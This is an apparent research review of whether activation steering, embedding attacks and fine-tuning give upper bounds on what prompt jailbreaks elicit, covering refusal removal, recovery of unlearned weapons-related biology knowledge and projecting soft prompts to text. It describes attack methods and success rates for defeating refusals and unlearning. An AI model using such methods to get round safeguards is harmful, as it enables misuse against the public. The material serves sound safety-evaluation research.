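| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.161 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.397 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3-8B after LAT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

The figures are the share of requests that the model answered without a standard refusal phrase. For the ordinary Llama-3-8B, the input attack reached 92.8%, so P is between 92.8% and 100%. The steering score of 99.0% is therefore at most 6.2 points above P and at most one point below it, even though steering produced states that no prompt can reach.

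On Gemma-3-270M, the input attack beat steering by 0.3 points, or about two requests. The difference is too small to matter in practice, but it means the steering score was not an upper bound on the input attack's score on this measure.

The LAT model is the best candidate for a loose bound. Steering succeeded on 91% of requests and the input attack on none, which supports the researchers' conclusion that a model vulnerable to steering may not be equally vulnerable to prompts. But we can learn almost nothing about P from a single failed input attack. The steering score is 91 points too high if no prompt works, but four points too low if some other prompt would succeed on 95% of requests.

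Restricted activation changes can also fall short of ordinary prompts. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes steering methods that imitate a prompt's effect on activations. Common methods, which add the same vector at every token, imitated prompts poorly. A method that pushes in a single direction, but by a different amount at each token, did better and compared well with prompting on two tests. But prompting remained stronger on a benchmark of detailed instructions, because the instructions were too complex for a single direction to represent. That benchmark measures how well a model follows instructions rather than its hidden abilities, but a tester who used only this kind of steering would have underestimated what prompts could do.

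### Near-matches and distant states

The theorems concern exact equality, which is far stricter than an evaluator needs. A random real number is almost surely not a fraction, but we can find fractions as close to it as we like. Similarly, a steered state that no prompt produces exactly might be very close to one that a prompt does produce, and the model might behave the same way in both. Mishra and colleagues leave this possibility to future work.

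The number of possible prompts gives a rough idea of how closely they could match a given internal state. GPT-2's context window holds 1,024 tokens, which allows about 10^4,814 full-length prompts. If their last-token vectors were evenly spaced over 768 dimensions, they would form a grid with nearly two million values in each dimension, and some prompt could come extremely close to any given state at one position.

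But steering changes the state at every position. If a question takes up the last 20 tokens, the 1,004 tokens before it must bring 20 × 768 numbers close to their steered values. The same calculation then allows only about two settings per dimension. Real activations are not evenly spaced, so these figures are not conclusive, but they suggest that matching one state is much easier than matching a whole sequence of states.

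*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) handles a similar problem for outputs by allowing a margin of error. If a user wants text with a formality score of 0.33, an output within 0.05 of that might count as reaching the target. An evaluator could likewise call an activation state reachable if some prompt comes close enough to it to produce the same behaviour. The hard part is choosing the margin, because a small change in activations can have a large effect or none, depending on its direction.

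Cheng and colleagues also give a statistical guarantee. If outputs are either safe or unsafe, and a tester draws 368 prompts at random from a chosen distribution, then with 95% confidence the tester will have seen each type of output that has at least a 1% chance of appearing. This guarantee works for typical use, but a dangerous prompt may be far rarer than one in a hundred. A tester looking for a password, for example, would need an impossible number of samples.

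An attack with a size limit might miss prompts that work through distant states. For example, a limit chosen to fit typical steering vectors might exclude the states that a long list of examples produces. Mishra and colleagues measured distance from the steered states, but a size limit applies to distance from the unsteered ones, so their measurements don't show whether this happens. Suppose the unsteered state is at 0 on a line and the steered state is at 1. A prompt that leads to −0.2 increases the distance from the steered state to 1.2, but it is only 0.2 from the unsteered state, well within a limit of 1.

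If a prompt can reach a state outside the limit, the bound is too low only if no state inside the limit works as well. For refusal, steering usually did at least as well as the simple input attack, so there is no sign that searching only small perturbations misses much. But refusal may be unusually easy to bypass, because a single direction in activation space can largely switch it off. Eliciting suppressed biology knowledge might require many changes at once, and a long prompt might make changes that a small perturbation cannot reproduce.

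### Reachable outputs

P depends only on what the model outputs, so two states that lead to the same answer are equally good for an attacker. Mishra and colleagues found a striking example. They showed Llama-3.2-1B a steered answer and asked it to copy the text. It copied the answer word for word, yet its activations at those positions still did not match the steered ones. The output was reachable although the steered states were not. (The prompt contained the answer, so the copy revealed nothing new about the model's abilities.)

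In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) study reachable outputs using control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems towards a desired result. They fix a text and let the user put a prompt of up to k tokens in front of it. An output is reachable if some such prompt makes the model produce it when the model always chooses the most likely next token. A model is "k-ε controllable" on a collection of texts and target outputs if prompts of up to k tokens can reach all but at most a fraction ε of the targets. For example, if ten tokens were enough for 97% of targets, k would be 10 and ε would be 0.03.

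They also prove a limit on what prompts can do to a single self-attention layer. The layer's output combines a contribution from the fixed text with one from the prompt. To reach a target vector, the prompt has to cancel whatever part of the fixed text's contribution points away from the target. Each prompt token can cancel at most γ, an amount that depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest size allowed for a token's vector. If the part to be cancelled is larger than kγ, no prompt of k tokens can reach the target.

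Suppose γ is 0.3 and the prompt has to cancel 4 units. Ten tokens can cancel at most 3, so the target is out of reach. Fourteen can cancel up to 4.2, so the theorem no longer rules it out. The limit holds for any vectors up to the allowed size, including those in an embedding attack. It is a true upper bound, which is what an evaluator wants, but it covers only one layer. Nobody has extended the proof to a full model, which has many attention layers with other operations between them.

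For whole models, Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts instead. They tested Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B, using short Wikipedia passages as the fixed text. Across 5,000 passages, prompts of at most ten tokens made the models produce the true next token more than 97% of the time. Prompts could also elicit a model's 75 most likely next tokens at least 85% of the time.

They then chose targets from the whole vocabulary, including the least likely tokens. On Falcon-7B, the search reached 46.43% of these targets. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets reached, unlikely tokens did not generally need longer prompts. An output's very low probability on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence that no prompt can produce it.

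The researchers call the remaining targets unreachable but acknowledge that their search gives only a lower bound on what is reachable. A better search or a longer prompt might have succeeded. The experiments also cover only one output token at a time, whereas a dangerous task may require thousands of suitable tokens in a row.

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that, for the transformer design used in most modern language models, almost any set of final-layer vectors has some continuous input embeddings that produce it. Each layer adds a contribution of limited size, f(x), to its input x. To get output y, one needs an x with x + f(x) = y, or equivalently x = y − f(x). Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution because f is continuous and bounded. The same argument can be repeated for each layer.

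As a demonstration, Jiang and Haghtalab found embeddings for which GPT-2's final layer decodes to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, written years after the model's training. The sentence cannot have been in GPT-2's training data, so it came from the attack, as in Fort's experiments with random targets. The proof does not guarantee that anyone can find such embeddings efficiently, and Jiang and Haghtalab say that it does not directly apply to typed prompts.

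### Steering and examples as changes in belief

If only outputs matter, steering might still predict what prompts can do, even though it works through different states. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single account of steering and in-context learning (picking up a behaviour from examples in the prompt). It treats the model as if it held beliefs about which behaviour is appropriate. In this account, examples add evidence for a behaviour, while steering changes how strongly the model favoured that behaviour before seeing them.

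They express this in log-odds. If a behaviour has probability p, its log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%. Their formula is:

log-odds = a·m + b + c·N^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the model's initial inclination. The researchers fit a, b, c and α to the model's behaviour. The exponent is less than one, so each additional example adds less than the one before.

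Suppose a = 2, b = −6, c = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the behaviour becomes more likely than not after 36 examples, because the square root of 36 cancels the −6. With a steering strength of 1 it takes 16 examples, and with a strength of 2 it takes 4.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. The statements expressed traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism, and prompts contained up to 128 examples. For steering strengths not used to fit the formula, predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the behaviour more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

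This is good evidence that steering can predict the effect of one family of prompts, but it doesn't make steering an upper bound. With the same invented numbers, steering at a strength of 2 without examples gives log-odds of −2, or a probability of 12%, while a prompt with 64 examples and no steering gives log-odds of +2, or 88%. A tester who stopped at a strength of 2 would report a bound that was far too low. Doubling the strength would match the prompt's effect if the formula still held, but Bigelow and colleagues found that it fails when steering is too strong. In some of their datasets, it held only for strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. If the model stops behaving coherently before steering matches the effect of the examples, no strength will give a safe bound.

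Mishra and colleagues reply that steering and in-context learning are not equivalent inside the model, because steering can produce states that no set of examples reproduces. This is a fair objection to calling them the same mechanism, but it does not refute the formula, which predicts the probability of an answer and does not require the activations to match.

The larger uncertainty is how far the formula extends. Bigelow and colleagues chose behaviours that a capable model can perform easily but normally avoids, treated each as either present or absent, and used only one method to build steering vectors. Answering "yes" to a statement about narcissism takes no expertise, unlike correcting a faulty laboratory procedure. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. For such a model, a bound based on steering would be little more than the model's ordinary score, and any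 prompt that worked would exceed it.

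## Side-by-side tests on suppressed knowledge and refusals

Che and colleagues compared activation attacks with known prompts on 65 models trained to lose their knowledge of weapons-related biology, and on nine models trained in different ways to refuse harmful requests. The activation attacks helped predict which of the 65 models were vulnerable to prompts. But fine-tuning attacks, which change the model's weights, were the ones that almost always scored at least as high as the best prompt.

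### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

All 65 models are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained it with eight "unlearning" methods, which aim to remove the model's knowledge of one subject and leave everything else intact. Several of these methods scramble the activations that biology texts produce, and another teaches the model to imitate somebody who doesn't know the subject. The researchers saved eight copies at even intervals during each method's training, giving 64 models, and added one that another team had released.

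They measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. It covers biology that is relevant to bioweapons but harmless in itself. To check that a method had removed this knowledge without ruining the model, they calculated an unlearning score:

score = (fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in general ability) / (0.70 − 0.25)

The score is the drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy minus the drop in general ability, divided by the original model's lead over guessing on WMDP-Bio. General ability is a weighted average of three other tests. The most successful method, representation rerouting, lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01, so it scored 0.43/0.45, or 0.96, out of a perfect 1.

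The researchers used five input attacks. Two use the model's gradients to choose tokens, one builds text from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and one uses a second language model to write and revise text. The fifth is an introduction the researchers wrote by hand.

They also used six tampering attacks: an embedding attack, an activation attack at layer 5, pruning (deleting the 15% of weights that matter least) and three kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, both used biology papers. Benign fine-tuning used ordinary Wikipedia text.

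Every attack had to be universal, and the researchers fitted the prompt, embedding and activation attacks on 64 questions that were not in the test.

### A tightly limited activation attack

The WMDP-Bio prompt opens with the line "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about biology." The activation attack adds a perturbation of limited overall size to that line's activations at layer 5 and uses the same perturbation for every question. It does not change the question's activations at that layer. The embedding attack has the same limits but acts at the first layer.

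With these limits, the containment proof no longer applies. By layer 5, the question's tokens have already attended to the original opening line, so even a perturbation of unlimited size might not have the same effect as typing a better opening line. The embedding attack avoids this problem, but its size cap may exclude some opening lines.

The competing prompts also put text in positions that neither activation attack can reach. One input attack inserts tokens between the question and the options, another adds text at the end, and the handwritten introduction is longer than the standard opening line. We can therefore learn whether these activation attacks exceed prompts only from the scores.

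The input attacks had plenty of compute. The more compute-intensive gradient-based one used up to 25,600 forward passes, while the activation attack used 600 forward and 600 backward passes. Che and colleagues also tried prompts with many examples and prompts translated into other languages, but dropped both because they consistently failed.

### The scores

For each unlearning method, the table shows the copy with the highest unlearning score.

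| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Tampering lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% | −4 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 40 |
| RMU (random misdirection) | 26% | 34% | 57% | 23 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 25 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 35 |
| ELM (imitated ignorance) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 33 |
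| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 38 |
| TAR (tamper-resistance training) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 7 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 32 |

The representation-rerouting model scored 28% with prompts alone, three points above guessing, so a tester who used only prompts would have concluded that it knew almost nothing. Tampering raised its score to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. TAR looks like the most robust method, but it badly damaged the model, which scored 0.12 on a test of conversation, compared with 0.78 for the unmodified Llama.

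The tampering column gives the result of the best of six attacks, and Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning was especially effective. We therefore can't tell from this column how well the activation attack did.

On the unmodified Llama, the best input attack scored 75% and the best tampering attack scored 71%, so an evaluator who took the tampering score as an upper bound would have been wrong. WMDP-Bio has more than 1,000 questions, which puts the sampling error on each score at about 1.3 points. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference, although picking the best of five input attacks inflates the 75% a little.

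A more likely explanation is that tampering works mainly by undoing suppression, and this model had no suppressed knowledge to recover. A prompt could still help the model use what it knew more effectively. This matters for dangerous-capability evaluations of helpful-only models, where evaluators worry that a better prompt could improve performance on abilities the model already shows.

We can also use the unmodified model to estimate how high P might be for the others. If unlearning left all the knowledge in place and some prompt could fully undo it, a suppressed model might score between 70% and 75%. The 71% for ELM is within that range, but the 57% for RMU is at least 13 points below it. So 57% is a conservative bound only if RMU destroyed some of the knowledge or no prompt can fully undo its effect. We can't tell whether either is true from the 23-point lead over the best known prompt.

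### Predicting which models give way

Across the 65 models, the success of input attacks correlated with the success of the embedding and activation attacks, of pruning, and of benign fine-tuning.

Che and colleagues then tried a harder test, using a secret input attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Only the authors affiliated with the institute knew how it worked. Correlations with this attack's success were weaker, and the researchers name only pruning and benign fine-tuning as still clearly correlated. The evidence that activation attacks predict the success of input attacks is therefore weaker for the input attack that most resembles an unforeseen one.

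The researchers also looked for common patterns with principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few combinations that preserve most of the variation. They measured the effects of eleven attacks on each model. Three combinations of these measurements explained 89% of the variation, which they take as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

This result is less striking than it seems because the input attacks nearly duplicate one another, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. The analysis also subtracts each attack's average first, so it can't show whether one attack tends to score higher than another. For the nine refusal models, three combinations explained 96%, but nine models allow at most eight combinations.

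In a more practical test, the researchers checked whether an evaluator who already has some input attacks would learn anything more from tampering. They fitted a formula that predicts the highest input-attack success on a model from the results of a few chosen attacks, then tested it on models from an unlearning method left out of the fitting. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 using input attacks alone and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, rose from about 59% to 69%.

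Most of this improvement may not come from attacking activations. LoRA fine-tuning appears in three of the five best three-predictor sets, the embedding attack in two, benign fine-tuning in one and the layer-5 activation attack in none. The five sets had almost equal errors, though, so this ranking is not firm.

Che and colleagues argue that the experiment understates what tampering adds. The two strongest input attacks correlate at 0.88, so an evaluator who lacks one can predict its results well from the other. A new attack might not correlate so closely with any known input attack, which would make tampering results more valuable. But tampering might also predict a new attack less well, as happened with the institute's secret attack.

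Predictions also transferred poorly to a different test. Scores on WMDP-Bio correlate at 0.64 with scores on the institute's own biology evaluation. After the researchers removed the part of the institute's scores that WMDP-Bio scores already predict, tampering success on WMDP-Bio predicted the rest only weakly, except for pruning and benign fine-tuning. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the result of attacking a model on one biology test holds for another.

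### Exceeding the best known prompt

For a cautious estimate, Che and colleagues took the better of two fine-tuning attacks, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning. They compared it with input attacks on both kinds of model:

| Models | Input attack | Where fine-tuning did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed biology knowledge | Best of the five | 64 of 65 models |
| Suppressed biology knowledge | The UK AI Security Institute's attack | 60 of 65 models |
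| Refusal models | Best of the five | 8 of 9 models |
| Refusal models | Cascade | Usually fell short |

Cascade, a proprietary attack from Haize Labs, works over several turns of conversation, while the tampering attacks used a single turn. Their success correlated with Cascade's but did not generally exceed it. A strong input attack can therefore beat the supposedly conservative estimate from tampering, at least for refusals. A longer or better fine-tuning attack might have done better, but an evaluator who had never seen Cascade would not have known that one was needed.

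The exception among the nine refusal models was an "uncensored" Llama that its developer had trained to comply with any request. Like the unmodified Llama on the biology test, it had little suppression to undo, and the tampering score failed as an upper bound for both models.

The wording of the claim has changed. *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, an earlier workshop paper by Che, Casper and colleagues, used the phrase "conservative high-side estimates". The first version of the full paper used "upper bound", and later versions use "conservative estimates". The later wording fits the evidence better, since a true upper bound would have no exceptions.

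The 64 successes are also weaker evidence than they appear because, as Che and colleagues acknowledge, the data points are not independent. All 65 models come from one base model, and most are successive copies from the same eight training runs. If the models were independent, one failure would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 7%. If each method counted as one observation, even eight successes out of eight would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

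These calculations also assume that future attacks will resemble the stand-ins in the experiment. But fine-tuning did worse against the institute's secret attack than against the five public ones, and it did worst against Cascade.

In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) argued that if a model has a harmful ability, fine-tuning has so far elicited it at least as well as any other method, even when the ability is hidden behind an unknown trigger. Casper concluded that resistance to brief fine-tuning could support a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for a model whose weights are secret.

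The results on suppressed knowledge mostly support this argument, but Cascade is a counterexample for refusals. Few models could have passed such a test anyway, because according to Casper, the best defences at the time withstood fine-tuning on at most dozens of examples.

### Recovering knowledge or supplying it

Fine-tuning is a valid test of suppressed knowledge only if it recovers what the model already knew rather than teaching it biology. The best evidence that it does comes from the shortest attack, in which Che and colleagues fine-tuned the suppressed models for a single step on 64 texts from biology papers outside the hazardous set. WMDP-Bio scores rose by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. One update on so few harmless texts could hardly have taught the models that much about weapons-related biology.

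They say all their fine-tuning took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes runs of 50 steps on 400 examples. This discrepancy doesn't affect the single-step result.

A stronger check is to attack a model that never learned the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text filtered to remove weapons-related biology. They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material for up to 10,000 steps, and the models still showed substantial resistance to learning it. The large gains that Che and colleagues got from a few steps were therefore almost certainly recovered knowledge. The two experiments used different base models, but the difference in the amount of fine-tuning is very large.

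O'Brien and colleagues' activation attacks used universal perturbations fitted on 32 held-out questions, at five depths from layer 0 to layer 30, without the earlier study's strict size cap. The results were less reassuring, because the attacks were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, even against filtered models. But they failed on a "cloze" version, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options side by side.

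O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the perturbations gave the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. One such trick, always choosing the longest answer, scores 46% on WMDP-Bio without any knowledge of biology. The attack raised the multiple-choice scores even though the researchers had already removed every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone.

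Held-out questions prevent an attack from succeeding by memorizing answers, but it can still learn a trick that works on all the questions. Che and colleagues used only the multiple-choice version, so some of their activation attack's success may have come from such tricks. Their best tampering scores, between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods, are too high to come from the longest-answer trick alone. An evaluator using an activation score as a bound should also run a cloze test, because a score inflated by guessing would be a loose bound.

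The filtered models also show how a tampering score could be too low. A prompt can supply knowledge that a model never had, which fine-tuning can't recover. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

Whether this counts towards P depends on the threat model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who has the right paper may gain little from a model that can read it. But an evaluator who allows pasted documents or web search must include them in the tampering test too. One defence, circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting), kept models from using the abstract. Every defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstract.

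### Activation attacks compared with weight attacks

Activation attacks seem to affect a model more like prompts than like fine-tuning. When Che and colleagues grouped the attacks by how similarly they affected the 65 models, the activation attack was closer to the input attacks than LoRA fine-tuning was to full fine-tuning. The first principal component in their analysis also separated the two fine-tuning attacks from all the others.

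This similarity is useful for prediction, because an attack that exploits the same weaknesses as prompts should succeed on the same models. A conservative bound depends more on how high the attack scores, and fine-tuning has the better record on that measure. The case for using activation attacks as a bound depends more on the proof that an attack with enough freedom can match any prompt, but the attacks in these experiments were too constrained for the proof to apply. Brief fine-tuning has no such proof, so its value as a bound depends entirely on results like the 64 out of 65.

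An evaluator can use the higher of the two scores, which is at least as likely to exceed P as either score alone, though it is also more likely to be far above P.

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of attack on more model families. They ran eight attacks that change weights and one embedding attack on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They measured success with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is.

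The most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model to comply with a particular style of jailbreak prompt. It averaged 0.84 across all 21, compared with 0.82 for ordinary full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA. The embedding attack had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so an evaluator who used only that attack on them would have missed much of what fine-tuning brought out.

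Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and rejected any that reduced the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%. Without this rule, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Such a model may agree to every harmful request and still be of little use to an attacker, so its compliance score would be a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

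Even with the rule, all 21 models scored above 0.74 under each model's most effective attack. This shows that tampering can reliably remove refusals and confirms that fine-tuning is also effective on other model families. But the benchmark includes no prompt attacks, so it doesn't test whether fine-tuning exceeds the best prompts on those models.

The same is true of the benchmark's experiments on larger models, which used only fine-tuning. LoRA on harmful examples raised Qwen3-32B's score to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct's to 0.93, compared with 0.83. The larger models were at least as easy to tamper with by this method. But an ability to follow complicated instructions might also make them respond better to elaborate prompts, so the gap between fine-tuning and prompting could grow or shrink with size.

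## From continuous attacks to real text

Users of a closed model can enter text but not vectors, so when an embedding attack makes the model comply, an evaluator wants to know whether some text would do the same. Researchers have checked whether embedding attacks succeed on the same models as prompts do, and have tried to turn successful embeddings back into words.

### Why embeddings are easier to search

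An embedding attack usually aims to make the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request, because a model that has started to comply tends to continue. The search can change every number in the embeddings at once, moving each in the direction that makes that opening more likely.

An attack can have a large effect while staying very close to the original word's embedding, because small changes to many numbers add up. Each embedding in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers. If changing any one of them by 0.001 raises the attacker's objective by 0.001, changing them all raises it by about 4.1 but moves the embedding a straight-line distance of only 0.064.

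The effects of small continuous changes poorly predict the effect of replacing one token with another, because a replacement is a large change. A token search can use these effects to shortlist replacements, but it then has to run the model on each candidate to find which ones help.

For a time, these difficulties made chat models look safer than they were. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) found that existing token searches had little success against them. To test whether the models were robust or the searches were weak, the researchers first found working prompts by brute force, then ran the attacks on the same search space. Since a working prompt was known to exist, any failure was due to the attack. A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) presented a far more successful token search, now known as GCG,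 which made mostly small improvements to earlier methods and found working prompts that they had missed.

### Refusals and forgotten facts

Embedding attacks did not need this refinement. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) used them to make the chat version of Llama-2-7B begin its answer affirmatively for every harmful request they tested, after an average of 8.8 steps. They measured only how the answers began, and some answers then kept repeating the same phrase.

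In a second paper, *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues used another model to judge whether the whole answer was harmful. They counted a request as a success if any of 20 attempts worked. Embedding attacks succeeded on 100% of requests, even against two circuit-breaker-trained models that had withstood nearly all earlier attacks. The embedding attacks took about a second per request, while the prompt attacks took between 4 and 37 minutes.

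On this test, the embedding score for Llama-2 equalled P, because a prompt attack using a template that people had adapted to the model by hand also succeeded on 100% of requests. Three automated prompt attacks succeeded on at most 34.5%, so without the hand-adapted template, the embedding score might have looked at least 65 points too high. Nobody had written such a template for the two circuit-breaker models, so their large gaps could mean either that the defence stops prompts or that nobody had tried hard enough.

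Schwinn and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama-2 that another team had trained to forget Harry Potter. On 55 questions about the books, the original model scored 34.5% and the unlearned one 3.6%. A universal embedding attack raised the unlearned model's score to 30.9%. The attack was optimized only to produce an affirmative opening, without using the answers, so it could not have supplied them directly.

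But the attacked model got 20 attempts at each question, while the original model got one. Without any attack, the unlearned model answered 27.8% of the questions correctly at least once in 100 sampled answers. Most of the apparent recovery may therefore have come from repeated attempts, some of which could have been lucky guesses.

Giving the attack more freedom also lowered its score. Attacks fitted to individual questions scored 25.5% with one free embedding, 21.8% with five and 20% with twenty. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the search gets better at producing the agreeable opening without making a correct answer more likely. This is awkward for anyone who wants a bound, because the containment argument is a reason to give the attacker many free positions.

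In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025) challenged the use of embedding attacks to test whether a model has unlearned something. They counted the free embeddings an attack needed to make Llama-2 give the answers to questions about invented authors. The average was 3.07 for a model that had never seen the material, 2.95 for one trained on it, and between 3.06 and 3.40 for models that had unlearned it. The differences were not statistically significant. A single embedding could also make the model produce 150 random characters.

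Chen and colleagues optimised for the answer itself, so their attack supplied the information, as Fort's did with random targets. Their result rules out audits that work this way, but not audits that optimise only for an agreeable opening, as the Harry Potter test did. However, that test had no control model trained without the books.

The number of free embeddings needed to bring out a behaviour can still be more informative than whether the attack succeeds. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) uses this number to measure how far a model is from showing the behaviour. But the number depends on how long the search runs. When Chen and colleagues raised their limit from 3,000 steps to 10,000, one or two embeddings were enough for every answer.

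### Good predictors that are not bounds

Embedding attacks also take little enough compute to run on many models, so they are an attractive way to predict the results of slower prompt attacks. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 33 open models and 300 harmful requests. Six prompt attacks generated 727 candidate prompts for each request, or more than seven million attempts across all models and requests. The six attacks together counted as successful on a request if any candidate drew an answer that two automated judges both classified as harmful.

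The researchers then tried to predict the full set's success rate on each model from three cheaper tests:

- an embedding attack
- a prefilled answer, where the tester writes the first words of the model's reply
- the plain request, with no attack at all

The full set took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on an H100, a data-centre processor. An embedding attack took about five seconds, and the other two tests took about one second each. At these rates, 300 requests take six days per model with the full set, 25 minutes with embedding attacks and five minutes as plain requests.

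The best predictor depends on the kind of correlation. Rank correlation measures whether two tests put the models in the same order. Across model families, it was 0.94 for plain requests, and 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. Linear correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, which matters to a tester who wants to convert one score into the other. By that measure, embedding attacks did well, at 0.87, and plain requests did poorly. Beyer and colleagues found that prefilled answers were generally the least useful of the three tests.

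Results from plain requests fit a line poorly because these requests usually succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models where nearly everything in the full set worked. Suppose one model answers 1% of plain requests and another 3%. The second is probably easier to attack, but we can't tell from these rates whether the full set would succeed on 30% of requests or 90%.

A plain request is one of the prompts an attacker could send, so its success rate cannot be higher than P. The test that ranked the models best therefore gives a lower bound on P, and in these experiments that bound was usually very low.

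The linear correlation of embedding attacks doesn't make them an upper bound either, since they could correlate just as well while scoring below the full set on every model. A tester who corrected for the shortfall could still forecast only what 727 prompts from six known methods can do.

Ranking models with plain requests can take many requests. If a model's true success rate is 1%, a tester who sends 50 requests has about a 61% chance of seeing no successes. With 300 requests, the chance falls to 5%. Beyer and colleagues found that embedding attacks ranked models better than plain requests did with fewer than 50 requests, but worse with more. As models become safer, testers will need more plain requests to tell them apart.

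### The projection problem

The obvious way to turn an embedding attack into a prompt is projection, which replaces each vector with the nearest token in the model's vocabulary. Schwinn and colleagues found that projection did not produce effective prompts.

In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the failure in a model that reasons step by step before answering. They searched for a single embedding that would keep the model reasoning indefinitely. On 50 mathematics problems, the model normally reached its 4,000-token limit 2% of the time, but it reached the limit every time when the embedding was placed before the problem. After projection, however, the attack's objective usually returned to its starting value.

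They then tried to make the embedding more tolerant of small errors by adding random noise during the search. The search still succeeded with noise ten times as large as the typical spread of values in the vocabulary's embeddings, but projection still removed the effect, possibly because a vector can withstand heavy noise by becoming much longer than any token's embedding, which also takes it further from every token. Projecting repeatedly during the search and using other measures of distance did not help.

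Projection can also fail because the vector is too close to a token. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, made small changes to the embeddings of a harmful request. On all four models they tested, projecting the changed embeddings to their nearest tokens returned the original request. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) likewise found that changes to embeddings could substantially alter a model's representations without changing the nearest tokens.

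*Prompt Waywardness* (2021) proposed more generally that any text of a given length, however irrelevant, has a continuous prompt near it that works almost as well as the best one. If so, you can learn little about why an embedding works from the words nearest to it.

Projection does not always fail, though. Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, added a penalty that pulls the embeddings towards the vocabulary's average embedding while the search runs. They compared the resulting text with projected text from Schwinn and colleagues' attack and with GCG, using 200 harmful requests per model. The table gives the share of requests that drew a considerably harmful answer:

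| Model | GCG (token search) | Projected, without penalty | Projected, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 5% | 31.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 21% | 14% | 48% |
| Falcon-7B | 45.5% | 13% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 24.5% | 60.5% |
| MPT-7B | 42% | 17% | 42% |

With the penalty, projected text did at least as well as GCG on every model. The penalty doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the new attack also differed from the old one in other ways. Without the penalty, it still scored 26.5% on Llama-2, compared with 5% for the older attack. The penalty mattered more on Vicuna, where the new attack scored only 17.5% without it. So whether an embedding still works after projection depends partly on how the tester searched for it.

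### What a failed projection proves

A projection tests one prompt, so a failed projection rules out only that prompt. Another string of tokens could have the same effect on the model even if it is far from the successful embedding.

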